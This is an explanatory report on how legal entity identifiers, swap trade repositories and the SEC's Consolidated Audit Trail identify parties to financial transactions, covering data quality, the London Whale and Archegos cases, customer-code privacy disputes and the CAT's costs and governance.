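In August 2026, with nearly 1.2 million codes lapsed, GLEIF gave the data in its system an average quality score of 99.99 out of 100. The score comes from 193 automated checks on the issuers' records, grouped under headings such as completeness, consistency and validity. No record failed either of the two "timeliness" checks that month. An overdue renewal evidently does not count as a failure if the record correctly shows the code as lapsed. The score therefore measures how well issuers maintain their records, and a well-maintained record can still contain a five-year-old address.

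Automated checks also miss errors that a person would notice. Anyone can challenge a record, and in August issuers closed 3,990 challenges, of which 2,750 led to a change. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 3.4 million records, but they depend on how many people check the records.

GLEIF has long held that a lapsed code remains valid. WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* reports that Stephan Wolf, Kech's predecessor, told a banking conference in Singapore that "an LEI that has been issued is a valid LEI". The US agencies took much the same view in their joint rule, noting that an unrenewed LEI can still identify an entity. They also noted that some of their forms accept one, so LEI Worldwide's advice to customers that a lapsed code cannot be used in regulatory reports is evidently not true everywhere.

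Wolf was right about identification, because issuers do not give a lapsed code to another entity. A creditor like Lehman's could still have used a lapsed code to identify which company owed it money. A lapsed code is less useful to a seller deciding whether to accept an order, because the company may have moved, been taken over or closed since the last check without the issuer knowing. LEI Worldwide says lapsed codes belong to entities that still operate, but nobody can be sure of that without a recent check.

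GLEIF has responded by adding a flag to each record that shows whether the record is current and includes the required information on parents. It is also recruiting banks and similar firms as "validation agents", which obtain and renew LEIs for their clients while doing the identity checks the law already requires. There were 23 at the end of 2025. Using validation agents could address the FSB's complaint about cost, since the bank has to collect most of the information anyway.

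### Few records name a parent

By June 2026, 99% of LEI holders had reported on their parents. Only 4% had named a direct parent with an LEI. Another 4% had a parent without one, 3% said the information was not public, and 89% reported that they had no direct parent under the system's definition. All of these answers satisfy the reporting requirement, so GLEIF's August report lists 3.2 million records with "complete parent information" but only about 141,000 with a link to a parent.

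Many of the 89% are probably correct. A parent here means an entity that consolidates the company in its accounts. A shop owned by its founder has no such parent, and neither does a company with hundreds of small shareholders. *gleif_ownership* (Peixoto, 2026), a network dataset built from GLEIF's files, lists ownership by a natural person among the accepted reasons for not naming a parent. The system was designed to group companies for accounting, so it does not identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls a company.

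The other exceptions leave gaps. In 2019 the FSB found that 56% of reported ultimate parents had no LEI. Financial regulators often cannot make such a parent get one, because it does not trade anything they regulate. Mexico had to pass legislation to deal with this. Confidential ownership is another obstacle, because the system has no way to collect information that it cannot publish.

Even when a record names a parent, the evidence may be weak. By June 2026, issuers had fully confirmed only 51.2% of the links to direct parents, and 42.6% of the links relied entirely on what the company had supplied. Peixoto's data, from October 2026, include four entities listed as their own parents and a few listed as more than 100% owned by someone else.

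### An LEI on the valve order

Suppose the manufacturer's buying agent had included an LEI in its order for 40,000 valves. The distributor's software could check the digits and look up the record in seconds, for free. It would find the manufacturer's official name, its address and the record's renewal date. This would prevent a common confusion, in which a seller has only the buyer's trading name or website and doesn't know which of several similarly named companies it is dealing with. If the code was genuine, the distributor would know which company to sue.

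But LEIs are public, so a fraudster's agent could copy the manufacturer's code into an order. Wrong codes also get into official records by mistake. Of the 773 entries in the LEI field of the SEC's register, 106 were not valid LEIs, and some were telephone numbers. One entry was a valid code but belonged to the fund's investment adviser instead of the fund. To rely on an LEI in an order from a stranger, the distributor would also need proof that the sender was acting for the code's holder. The verifiable LEI, a set of credentials built on the code, is meant to supply this proof.

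The LEI would also not show which of the buying agent's thirty copies had placed the order, or that the manufacturer had set a €50,000 limit.

A current LEI also doesn't mean that its holder can pay. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts unless it has guaranteed them, so the distributor may be wrongly reassured if the record of a subsidiary with little money names a wealthy parent. The link to the parent helps a bank add up its exposure to a group, which is what regulators wanted after Lehman, but it does not give the bank a claim against the rest of the group.

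Some principals cannot get an LEI. The US agencies' joint rule records objections that the code is unavailable to individuals acting outside a business, and to sole proprietorships and general partnerships in some states. A distributor that accepted orders only from agents with an LEI would turn away a self-employed plumber in one of those states. To deal with the plumber's agent, it would need another way to identify the customer, such as the bank account or card used to pay for the valves.

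## Swap trade repositories: reporting who is on each side of a trade

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments calculated in different ways, such as interest at a fixed rate for interest at a rate that moves with the market. Usually neither pays anything at the start, so a party can take on a large risk without anyone outside the deal noticing.

Suppose a bank and a pension fund agree to a ten-year swap on $100 million. Each year the bank will pay the fund 4%, and the fund will pay the bank the market rate. If the market rate is 3%, the bank owes $4 million and the fund owes $3 million, so the bank pays the $1 million difference. If the rate rises to 6%, the fund pays the bank $2 million, and the bank will probably want collateral in case rates stay high.

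Before 2008, the two parties to a swap often held the only records of it. The day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had used swaps to guarantee other firms against losses on debt. No regulator had a database that showed how much AIG might owe, or to whom. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that parties should report all privately negotiated derivatives, including swaps, to trade repositories, which are databases that regulators can search. *Disruptive Data* (O'Malia, 2014) lists this as one of four reforms, along with trading on exchanges or platforms, central clearing, and higher capital requirements for uncleared contracts. Scott O'Malia was then a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps.

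### One swap from agreement to expiry

The CFTC's *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements*, in the eCFR, require one side to report the swap for both. If only one side is a swap dealer, as the bank is here, the dealer reports. Two dealers, or two ordinary companies, agree which of them will report.

Suppose the bank and the fund agree to the swap by phone on a Monday. The bank's software assigns the swap a unique transaction identifier (UTI). This code has up to 52 characters and includes the bank's LEI, so two firms can't create the same one by accident. The bank sends the UTI to the fund, and both must use it in all their records of the swap.

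By the end of Tuesday, the bank must send a repository the terms of the swap, the UTI and an LEI for each side. If the fund has no LEI, the trade can still go ahead, but the bank must try to get one assigned. If that fails, the bank must give the CFTC the fund's identity and contact details. The rules expressly require dealers and other registered firms to renew their LEIs, but not customers like the fund. The repository's software checks the report for missing or badly formed entries. If the report fails, the bank has not met its duty and must send it again.

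The fund might have left the deal to an asset manager that trades for several funds at once. The manager is then a legal agent, and the funds are the real counterparties. The manager can agree to one large swap first, but it must tell the bank within eight business hours which funds are parties to it. The bank then reports a separate swap, with its own identifier, for each fund.

Many swaps go to a clearing house, a company that steps between the two sides and takes on the risk that either will fail to pay. Two new swaps replace the original, one between the clearing house and each party. The clearing house reports the original swap's identifier with the new ones, so a regulator can still find out who originally traded with whom.

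While the swap runs, the bank reports the swap's current value and the collateral every business day. If another fund takes over the pension fund's side, the bank has one business day to report the change. The bank must correct any error within seven business days of discovering it, and a fund that notices an error must tell the bank within three. If the parties end the swap early, the bank reports that too. Both parties keep their records for at least five years after the swap ends.

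Firms easily forget to report that a swap has ended. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the EU's repositories, and its *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) describes hundreds of thousands of derivatives that the repositories still listed as open, although their latest valuations dated from 2015 to 2018. Some had probably ended years earlier, and a regulator who counted those would overstate what a party owed.

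### One report or two

The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires both sides of a swap to report it. In 2025 the EU had 184,000 reporting counterparties and an average of 35.6 million open positions, according to slides for ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026). The repositories pair two reports that have the same unique transaction identifier (UTI) and the same two parties. They then check whether the other terms match, such as the amount and the end date.

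Suppose the bank has two clients with similar names, the pension fund and a sister fund, and an employee files the swap under the sister fund. The sister fund's LEI is genuine and up to date. If the parties were in the EU, the repositories would receive these two reports, shown here with simplified codes:

| | Bank's report | Pension fund's report |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | BANK0417 | BANK0417 |
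| Reporting party | Bank | Pension fund |
| Other party | Sister fund | Bank |

The reports identify the parties differently, so both appear as unpaired, and the bank and the fund have to find out why.

In the United States, the repository would receive only the bank's report, which would pass every automatic check. Every 30 days the bank must compare the repository's data with its own records, but those records contain the same mistake. The fund must point out the error if it notices it, but it has no duty to look for one. Until somebody noticed, a regulator adding up each fund's swaps would count $100 million too little for the pension fund and $100 million too much for its sister fund.

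The American check works better when the bank's records are right and the repository's are wrong, for example because a report never arrived. But if the bank forgot to record the swap, it would not appear in the US data, while the EU data would still include the fund's unmatched report. In 2020 ESMA found between 3.2 million and 3.7 million open derivatives that apparently only one party had reported, or 8% to 9% of the contracts for which it expected two reports. Some of the missing reports were probably not required, because countries defined derivatives differently and some firms reported more than they had to.

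An unpaired report does not show which side made the mistake, so both may have to investigate. The EU system also depends on the two reports being independent, but often they are not. ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) explains that when a bank trades with a non-financial company whose derivatives business is below a set threshold, the bank alone is responsible for both reports. The company is responsible only for details that the bank could not be expected to have.

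The manufacturer from the valve order would probably be below the threshold. If it made a swap with the bank and the bank confused it with another client, the bank could put the wrong code in both reports, and the reports would still pair perfectly.

### Millions of reports without a partner

For years, EU repositories failed to pair a large share of the reports they received. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* gives what was thought to be the first official figure, which ESMA disclosed after a freedom of information request. Cappitech, a company that sells reporting services, cites ESMA figures showing that repositories paired 40% of submissions in February 2020 and 53% in January 2021. Cappitech says the rate settled at around 60% after UK firms left the EU system. In its review of 2021, ESMA still counted about 5 million derivatives that should have been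 paired but were not.

Mistaken identity was only one reason reports went unpaired. Some parties had no arrangement for sharing the UTI, so each side reported the same swap under a different code. Others reported too many trades or too few. With about 40% of reports unpaired, a swap filed under the wrong fund would have been very hard to pick out.

The pairing rate has since improved a great deal. ESMA puts the share of open contracts left unpaired at about 30% in mid-2024 and 10% to 12% at the end of 2025. The comparison with earlier years is rough, because Cappitech's figures for 2020 and 2021 are shares of submissions.

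ESMA gave no overall rate for matching, a stricter test than pairing because two paired reports can still disagree about the amount. *ESMA Data Quality Report Raises the Bar*, from DTCC, a company that runs repositories, still lists both pairing and matching among the critical weaknesses.

Fines probably had little to do with the improvement. In 2024, national regulators across the EU took two measures over EMIR reporting, one of them a €90,000 fine. They achieved more by contacting firms directly. In one exercise, ESMA asked the regulators to raise 228 reporting problems with 86 firms or other bodies responsible for reports. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of the 228.

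### The London Whale: reports that staff could not use

Trade reports can reveal a dangerous position only if they name both parties correctly and the reporting rules cover the trade. Somebody must also be able to add up a party's trades across all its counterparties, and the regulator needs software and staff that can analyse the result.

In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit swaps that its London office had built up. Other traders called the trader responsible the London Whale because his positions were so large. O’Malia (2013) told compliance officers in a March 2013 speech, *CFTC’s Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, that the regulator's staff "cannot find the London Whale in the current data files".

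The CFTC could not have used these reports to prevent the loss, because dealers did not have to report such swaps until the beginning of 2013. O'Malia argued that staff could not have found a position of that size even with the reports. The CFTC had specified what to report but not the format, so more than 70 dealers reported in more than 70 formats. The rules required over a thousand data fields per swap, many of which arrived empty, and the agency's programs crashed when loading the files. O'Malia did not suggest that the reports named the wrong parties.

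O'Malia had reasons to stress the problem, since he chaired the CFTC's technology committee and had criticized how quickly the agency wrote its rules. But a year later he described much the same situation, telling a London conference in March 2014 that the CFTC had no single database of swaps. To find a swap, staff had to search each of four repositories separately and scroll through more than 200 columns of data. Producing the agency's weekly swaps report took two economists working full time.

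The London Whale was therefore mainly a failure to use the data in the repositories. Another problem was that nobody could readily combine the data from all four.

### Archegos: swaps that nobody had to report

Archegos Capital Management invested the personal fortune of a trader named Bill Hwang. By March 2021 it had used swaps with several banks to bet heavily on a few stocks. When some of those stocks fell, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for collateral. The banks lost more than $10 billion between them, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

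Each bank knew that Archegos was its customer and how much Archegos had bet with it, but not how much Archegos had bet across all the banks. Archegos misled the banks about that total. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud.

Every bank had identified Archegos as its counterparty, but no US regulator could add up the swaps because US reporting did not yet cover them. Swaps on individual stocks fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rather than the CFTC, and the SEC's reporting rules took effect only in November 2021, twelve years after the G20 decision and eight months after Archegos collapsed.

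If the rules had applied in time, an SEC analyst could have searched for Archegos's swaps and calculated its total bet on each stock. The banks would still not have known the total, because repositories give the parties' names to regulators but not to other traders. An official would therefore have had to notice the position and act on it.

An agent that buys on credit from many sellers could create the same problem. Even if every seller correctly identifies the company behind the agent, that company could owe far more than it can pay.

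### Repairs, and what they cost

In 2020 the CFTC addressed the problem of 70 formats by setting a common list of data fields and publishing technical specifications for reporting them. It also changed who checks the data. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US law behind swap reporting, had required repositories to confirm the accuracy of each report with both parties. The repositories objected that they could not know whether a report was true because they take no part in the trades.

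A repository's software can reject an end date that falls before the start date, but without a copy of the contract it cannot detect that a trade reported as nine years was agreed for ten. The 2020 rules moved the check to the reporting party, which has the contract but is checking its own report. Smaller firms must check every quarter instead of every 30 days, and every firm must log the errors it finds.

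The EU replaced its reporting standards in April 2024, in a reform called EMIR Refit. All reports now use the same file format, and a standard code identifies many of the products. The number of fields that repositories compare rose from 53 to 149, according to S&P Global's *EMIR REFIT Reconcilable Fields & ESMA Data Quality Report* (2023).

Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats* reports that 20% of records were rejected for errors when the new rules began, up from 1.4% before. The rate later fell to between 1% and 2.5%. Firms also had to bring about 12 million older contracts up to the new standard, and they had done all but 2% of these by February 2025.

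Comparing more fields also produces more mismatches that do not matter. One new field is the name of the index on which a contract is based. Firms enter it as free text, so two reports of the same trade can differ only by an abbreviation. ESMA now plans to have supervisors treat mismatches in that field more leniently.

ESMA began a wider review in June 2025 and published its recommendations in July 2026. It estimates that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on reporting under EMIR and two related laws. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated it from a survey of only 30 organisations. Two-sided reporting is one of the three main sources of this cost, and the largest for non-financial companies. Most of its expense comes from investigating reports that disagree.

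ESMA considered full one-sided reporting but rejected it because regulators would lose the independent second report that lets them check the first. It instead recommended that banks and other financial firms report for both sides in all their trades with non-financial companies, including the larger companies that still report for themselves. Repositories could then stop comparing the two sides' reports for those trades.

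This would save many companies a lot of work and affect relatively few contracts. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of those with a duty to report, but they account for less than 10% of reported trades. But nobody outside the bank would routinely check whether the bank had named the right company. ESMA accepts that firms' internal controls will matter more when only one side reports. It has not yet decided who should report trades between two financial firms, which make up most of the market.

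In the longer term, ESMA wants firms to report each transaction once, in a single format that satisfies all three laws. It expects this to cut annual costs by 22% to 24%. Legislators would have to agree first, and even if they do by mid-2028, ESMA does not expect the new system to be running before the second half of 2031.

### What regulators can do now

In 2008 a regulator who wanted to know a firm's total exposure through swaps had to ask the firm or each of its counterparties. EU authorities can now calculate much of it themselves. During the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, national regulators checked EMIR data almost daily to monitor derivatives markets. When several US regional banks got into trouble in 2023, regulators used the data to see whether firms in their own countries stood to lose money.

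ESMA staff have also used the reports to test investment funds that help pension schemes match their assets to the pensions they will owe. These funds hold many interest rate swaps like the one between the bank and the pension fund. In September 2022, UK interest rates rose so fast that such funds had to sell government bonds to raise cash for collateral. The sales pushed bond prices down further until the Bank of England intervened.

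The ESMA study covered EU funds that invest in pounds. The researchers combined the EMIR reports with data on the funds' borrowing and other holdings. They then recalculated the swaps' value after a series of interest rate rises and estimated how much collateral the funds would have to hand over. The Bank of Italy published part of the work in 2025, according to ESMA. A single bank could not have done this study because it would have seen only its own swaps with each fund.

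The data still have large gaps. At the end of 2025, about 10% of open contracts in the EU had no reported value, so a regulator could see that a swap existed but not what either side stood to lose. The European Central Bank considers poor data quality a significant obstacle to using the reports fully.

### Two reports of the valve order

Suppose the law required both companies in the valve order to report it, with a shared identifier and an LEI for each side. If the manufacturer's agent had ordered 4,000 valves and the distributor's agent had changed the number to 40,000, the two reports would disagree. If the reports followed the same timetable as swap reports, both companies could learn of the discrepancy within a day or two, perhaps before the valves were shipped.

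But if the manufacturer's agent had ordered 40,000 by mistake, both reports would say 40,000 and match in every field. Like an LEI, the reports would not show the manufacturer's spending limit or which copy of its agent had placed the order. Swap reports name the parties to a finished trade. US stock regulators had to build a separate database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to track the orders that lead to trades.

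## The Consolidated Audit Trail: following each US stock order to a customer

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) puts the fall in the Dow Jones index of large companies at around 9%. Trading programs had traded with one another on about a dozen exchanges and many private venues, and no regulator had one record covering all their activity. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish their explanation of this "flash crash".

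Regulators got much of their information from "blue sheets", questionnaires that brokers filled in on blue paper for decades. The system became electronic in the late 1980s but kept its name. A regulator asks a broker about a stock and a period, and the broker sends back its trades and identifies the customers behind them. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they don't show cancelled orders.

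Some databases did record orders, but each covered only part of the market. One held stock orders and another held options orders. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), such sources were hard to combine because staff had to translate one format into another and match records that sometimes had no field in common.

The SEC proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. Rule 613, adopted in July 2012, required the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, to design the system together. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA reported that the CAT was fully running on 15 July 2024.

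### Five years to charge one trader

British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, in April 2015. US prosecutors accused him of helping to cause the flash crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. Sarao had offered large numbers of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index for sale, which made other traders expect a fall, and had profited when prices moved. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash, and the regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him.

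Identifying him accounted for little of the five-year delay, because the Chicago exchange where he traded had questioned him about his orders as early as 2009. Investigators began to look closely at his trading only after another trader studied the order data and reported a suspicious pattern.

*Who Pays and How Much?*, a blog post by the law firm Norris McLaughlin, says that the crash led to the CAT and that investigators later traced the crash to abusive trading in London. But the CAT would not have recorded any of Sarao's orders, because it covers stocks and listed options, which the SEC regulates, and his orders were for futures, which the CFTC regulates. Anyone investigating a similar crash today would still have to combine CAT data with separate futures records.

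### From an order to an account

Suppose an investor asks her broker to buy 500 shares. The broker reports the order to the CAT with the time and its own code for her account. When the broker sends the order to an exchange, both firms report the transfer, using the same order reference. The exchange then reports that it has filled 300 shares. When the broker sends the remaining 200 to a second exchange, the broker and that exchange each report the new transfer.

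Brokers must submit the day's events by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The CAT's software links reports with matching references into one history, from the investor's instruction to the last trade or cancellation. If an exchange notices a strange trade, an analyst can follow this history back to the broker where the order began and to the account code there.

The broker makes up the account code instead of using the real account number. The code identifies the same account each time, but it means nothing at another broker. If the CAT had only these codes, a person with accounts at five brokers would look like five people.

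### Joining accounts at different brokers

The CAT connects the accounts using the customer's tax number, without storing it. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) describes the two stages of this process.

In the first stage, the broker puts the customer's tax number through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same number produces the same string at every broker. The broker sends the string to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from its other information about the account. In the second stage, the CAT converts the string into a customer code, which the brokers never learn, and attaches it to every order from that customer's accounts. The customer code is a pseudonymous identifier, meaning that it marks the same party each time without showing a name.

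Suppose a trader called Nora Field has accounts at Broker A and Broker B, and a share is trading at $50.00. Through Broker A she offers 20,000 shares for sale, intending to cancel. Other traders' programs take the offer as a sign that the price will fall, and they lower their own prices to $49.90. Field buys 2,000 shares through Broker B, cancels the offer at Broker A, and sells her shares when the price recovers. Her profit is 10 cents a share, or $200. Simplified, the CAT's records would look like this:

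| Time | Broker | Account code | Event | Customer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A | A-7731 | Offers 20,000 shares at $50.05 | C-58 |
| 10:00:04 | B | B-204 | Buys 2,000 shares at $49.90 | C-58 |
| 10:00:05 | A | A-7731 | Cancels the offer | C-58 |
| 10:00:20 | B | B-204 | Sells 2,000 shares at $50.00 | C-58 |

Broker A knows only that a customer changed her mind about a sale, and Broker B knows only that a customer made a small profit. Neither would have much reason to report her. An analyst who sorts the records by customer code can see both halves of the scheme and whether Field repeats it 50 times a day for $10,000.

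The analyst does not yet know her name but can get it from either of the two brokers by asking who holds the account. An investigator who already suspects Field and has her tax number can instead enter it to get her customer code, then use the code to find all her orders in stocks and options.

### Where the trail stops

The CAT defines a customer as the holder of the account at the broker and anyone else whose instructions the broker may accept for that account. If Field had let an AI agent trade for her, the four records above would probably look the same. They would lead to her, but they would not show which agent had placed the orders or what she had allowed it to do. Some European rules require firms to label the algorithm behind an order.

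Field might instead have subscribed to a service that trades for 5,000 people through one account in its own name. The service would then be the broker's customer, and all 5,000 subscribers would share its code. A regulator who asked the broker for a name would get the name of the service, and would then have to ask the service to identify Field. The same problem arises when a foreign bank trades in the United States for its own clients.

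Only regulators can look up a customer in the CAT. The person who sold 2,000 shares to Field at $49.90 has no access to it and cannot ask Field's broker who she is. This rarely matters for payment in the stock market, because a clearing house guarantees that the seller gets the money. The distributor in the valve order has no such guarantee. If valve orders went into a database like the CAT, a regulator could find the manufacturer, but the distributor would need a legal right to the name to use it to claim its €480,000.

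### How the names disappeared

The plan of 2016 would have put every customer's name, address, date of birth, tax number and account number in the CAT, in a separate database from the orders. The SEC abandoned this in three stages:

- **March 2020:** The SEC dropped tax numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth, and approved the two-stage code as a substitute. Brokers still had to report a name, an address and a year of birth. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, called this "phone book" information, as InvestmentNews' *Trade group sues SEC to stop collection of retail investor data* reports.
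- **February 2025:** Brokers no longer had to report even those three details for people with US tax numbers. They could continue if they wanted to, and they still had to report names for foreign customers and legal entities.
- **January 2026:** An order of 13 January ended the reporting of names and addresses for everyone, including legal entities, and of the tax numbers that identify US employers. It also told the exchanges to delete the details they had already collected.

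Protecting company records also protects people's privacy. The Financial Information Forum, a trade group that commented on the plan, pointed out that these records often contain people's names, addresses and birth dates. Employer numbers were also a risk because they have nine digits, like social security numbers, so a broker could easily enter a person's social security number in the employer number field. A company's number still goes through the two-stage process, so the company keeps its customer code.

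The exchanges proposed to wait nine to twelve months after moving the remaining data to a new system, then spend two or three months deleting the old details. On that timetable, some of the old data will probably still exist in 2027.

The CAT still records a customer's LEI if there is one, and the exchanges argued that regulators could use it to look up a company's name. According to figures the exchanges gave the SEC, 37,627 of the about 4.24 million US legal entities in the CAT had an LEI (0.9%), as did 36,121 of the 143,793 foreign entities (25%). More than 98% of all the companies in the database therefore had no LEI that regulators could use to find their names.

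The SEC also assigns an identifying number to each large trader. *SEC Probes Audit Trails*, from PRIA, explains that SEC rules define a large trader as anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month. Brokers report the large trader's number to the CAT, and the SEC knows who has it.

### Asking the broker for a name

Regulators have gone back to using blue sheet requests to identify most customers. These requests are more precise than they were in 2010, because regulators can see in the CAT which broker and account to ask about. If one customer code leads to accounts at several brokers, regulators can get the customer's name from any one of those brokers.

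The SEC accepted that regulators would lose the ability to search by name or address. Its staff had also found that getting a name from a broker could take materially longer than finding it in the CAT, though the delay generally did not hold up investigations. The SEC admitted that getting the information from brokers might sometimes take so much effort that a regulator would give up or change what it was doing.

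Foreign customers are even harder to trace. Most have no US tax number, so a broker starts from another government document. If a British customer showed a passport to one broker and a different document to another, the two strings would differ and the CAT would create two customer codes. Regulators used to catch such duplicates by comparing names, addresses and birth years, but the order removed those details. Brokers have instructions on which document to use, and these should make duplicates rarer. Even so, the SEC conceded that the change could delay "swift and covert actions to protect U.S. markets".

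The blue sheets also have a privacy problem because they include complete social security numbers in plain text. A regulator who asks for one name may receive the kind of data that the SEC wanted to keep out of the CAT. *A Safer CAT for Investors*, published by SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, describes a better arrangement that SIFMA had proposed years earlier. Regulators would send an account code through an automated system and get back only the details they needed. In January 2026, the SEC urged the exchanges and brokers to build such a system but did not require it.

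### The argument over a central list of investors

A database of the name, address and trades of every American with a brokerage account would be very attractive to thieves, who could use the personal details to impersonate investors to brokers, or brokers to investors. Mark Uyeda, the SEC's acting chairman in February 2025, gave this reason for removing those details from the CAT and said it could work without them, according to FTF News' *The SEC is exempting personal data from the CAT process*. A few weeks earlier, FINRA's head had called for the same change in FINRA's *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors*, and warned that regulators must keep enough anonymised trading data to oversee the market.

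Insiders are a risk as well as hackers. In July 2026 the SEC's inspector general reported on a leak of the agency's case files, and the American Securities Association, a trade group that has fought the CAT for years, presented the report as proof of the danger (InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026)). A former employee had improperly obtained and shared information about investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington planted a tracking device on every American investor*, an opinion piece in favor of abolishing the CAT. Because the leaked material came from investigations, the incident is evidence of how well the SEC controls staff access to secrets in general, but it does not show that anyone had leaked customer records from the CAT.

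Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the January order. It argued that identifying customers was one of the CAT's basic purposes, and that thieves could still steal the same details from banks and brokers. The SEC answered that the exchanges could at least remove the risks under their own control. This is a fair point about the central database, since a thief who broke into the old CAT might have got the details of every broker's customers instead of just one broker's.

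The dispute has since moved to the customer code. The Financial Information Forum warned that thieves could reverse the code's first stage. A social security number has nine digits, so there are only a billion possibilities, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all in seconds. A thief who stole the hashed strings could match them against the results to find the social security numbers. Each broker could prevent this by mixing its own secret into the calculation, but then Field's number would produce different strings at Broker A and Broker B, and the CAT could no longer link her accounts.

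The Forum wanted the CAT to stop keeping the strings once it had created the customer codes. The exchanges replied that the CAT needs them to recognise a returning customer. Without them, it would assign Field a new code every time a broker reported her. The strings therefore remain in the isolated part of the system, where a few approved staff can get temporary access to deal with faults.

A customer code can also reveal a great deal about an investor, even without a name attached. SIFMA pointed out that once a regulator has linked a code to an investor, it could in theory follow all of that investor's trades forever, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The New York Stock Exchange, writing for a group of exchanges, said that the codes pose no privacy risk because they contain no personal information. That is true until someone looks up the code, but SIFMA was concerned about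 what happens afterwards. The SEC relies on access rules and logs to prevent such misuse.

Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* reports that in June 2026 the American Securities Association asked the SEC to abolish the customer code. The association believes that order records and the brokers' own account codes are enough for surveillance. They would not be enough in Field's case, because the CAT would still contain all four events but nothing would connect account A-7731 with account B-204. An analyst suspicious of the cancelled offer would have to get her name from Broker A and then ask every other broker whether she was a customer. This kind of tracing already became slower when the CAT dropped names, and dropping the code as well would remove much of the reason for having a shared database.

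### What regulators have done with it

In December 2022 the SEC charged Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a large asset manager, and Alan Williams, a day trader. It alleged that Billimek told Williams about big orders his employer was about to place, and that Williams traded ahead of them, for profits of at least $47 million. SEC staff uncovered the scheme by using CAT data to compare the timing of the employer's orders with that of Williams's. Regulators would once have had to gather the two sets of orders from different sources.

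When the SEC brought the case, the CAT was still 19 months from full operation and its customer database was incomplete. This suggests much of the CAT's value comes from its detailed record of orders. One successful case cannot show how many schemes regulators would have missed without it.

SEC staff also used the CAT to study the sudden rise of GameStop shares in January 2021. They found that the number of accounts trading the stock in a day rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. They also found that investors who had bet against GameStop and were buying shares to limit their losses made only a small part of all the purchases, although many people had blamed them for the rise. Staff did not need customers' names for this work. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, gives two more examples in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding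 Model* from when the system was still unfinished: studies of the payments that brokers receive for sending orders to particular firms, and of the prices that customers get.

### Over four times the estimate

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The main reason was that markets had become much busier than planned, and every record adds to the cost of processing and storage. The 2016 plan assumed that the CAT would take in 58 billion records a day, and the SEC says that actual volumes have been significantly higher.

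The 2026 budget is lower, at roughly $156 million according to PRIA. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the SEC let the exchanges scale back some of the CAT's functions to save money. Removing the names saves little by comparison. The exchanges estimate that it will save $7 million to $9 million a year, after a one-time expense of about $5 million, so the argument for it is mostly about security.

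Who should pay has been as controversial as the amount. According to CAT NMS Plan's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?*, the exchanges and FINRA covered the whole cost from 2012. In September 2023 the SEC approved a fee on each share traded, to be split between exchanges and brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued.

A federal appeals court struck down the fee plan in July 2025. It held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their own share of the costs on to brokers, and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The court put its ruling on hold so the SEC could redo the analysis, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports. The judges did not decide whether the CAT itself is lawful. Its opponents say it violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans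 from unreasonable searches, and the SEC disagrees. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* put a revised fee plan in place in March 2026.

Brokers also objected to how the exchanges ran the system. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the CAT's governance for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns". SIFMA represents firms that pay the fees, but the incentive problem it describes is real, because the exchanges decided what to build and could recover their costs from others under the 2023 plan.

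### The SEC's plan to run the CAT itself

The SEC asked for comments on the future of the CAT in April 2026, and on 20 November it proposed to take ownership of the system, which Congress would pay for out of the federal budget. The proposal, number 2026-23951 in the Federal Register, would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the change would cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. The article does not give the baseline year for that figure, and the 2026 budget is already about $92 million below that of 2025.

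SIFMA welcomed the plan, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), as did the American Securities Association. Several exchanges had already told the SEC that they favoured federal funding for the CAT, which would relieve them and the brokers of the cost. Nasdaq and Cboe, two of the largest exchange groups, also asked for equal access to the data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). They would need it to continue policing trading across exchanges.

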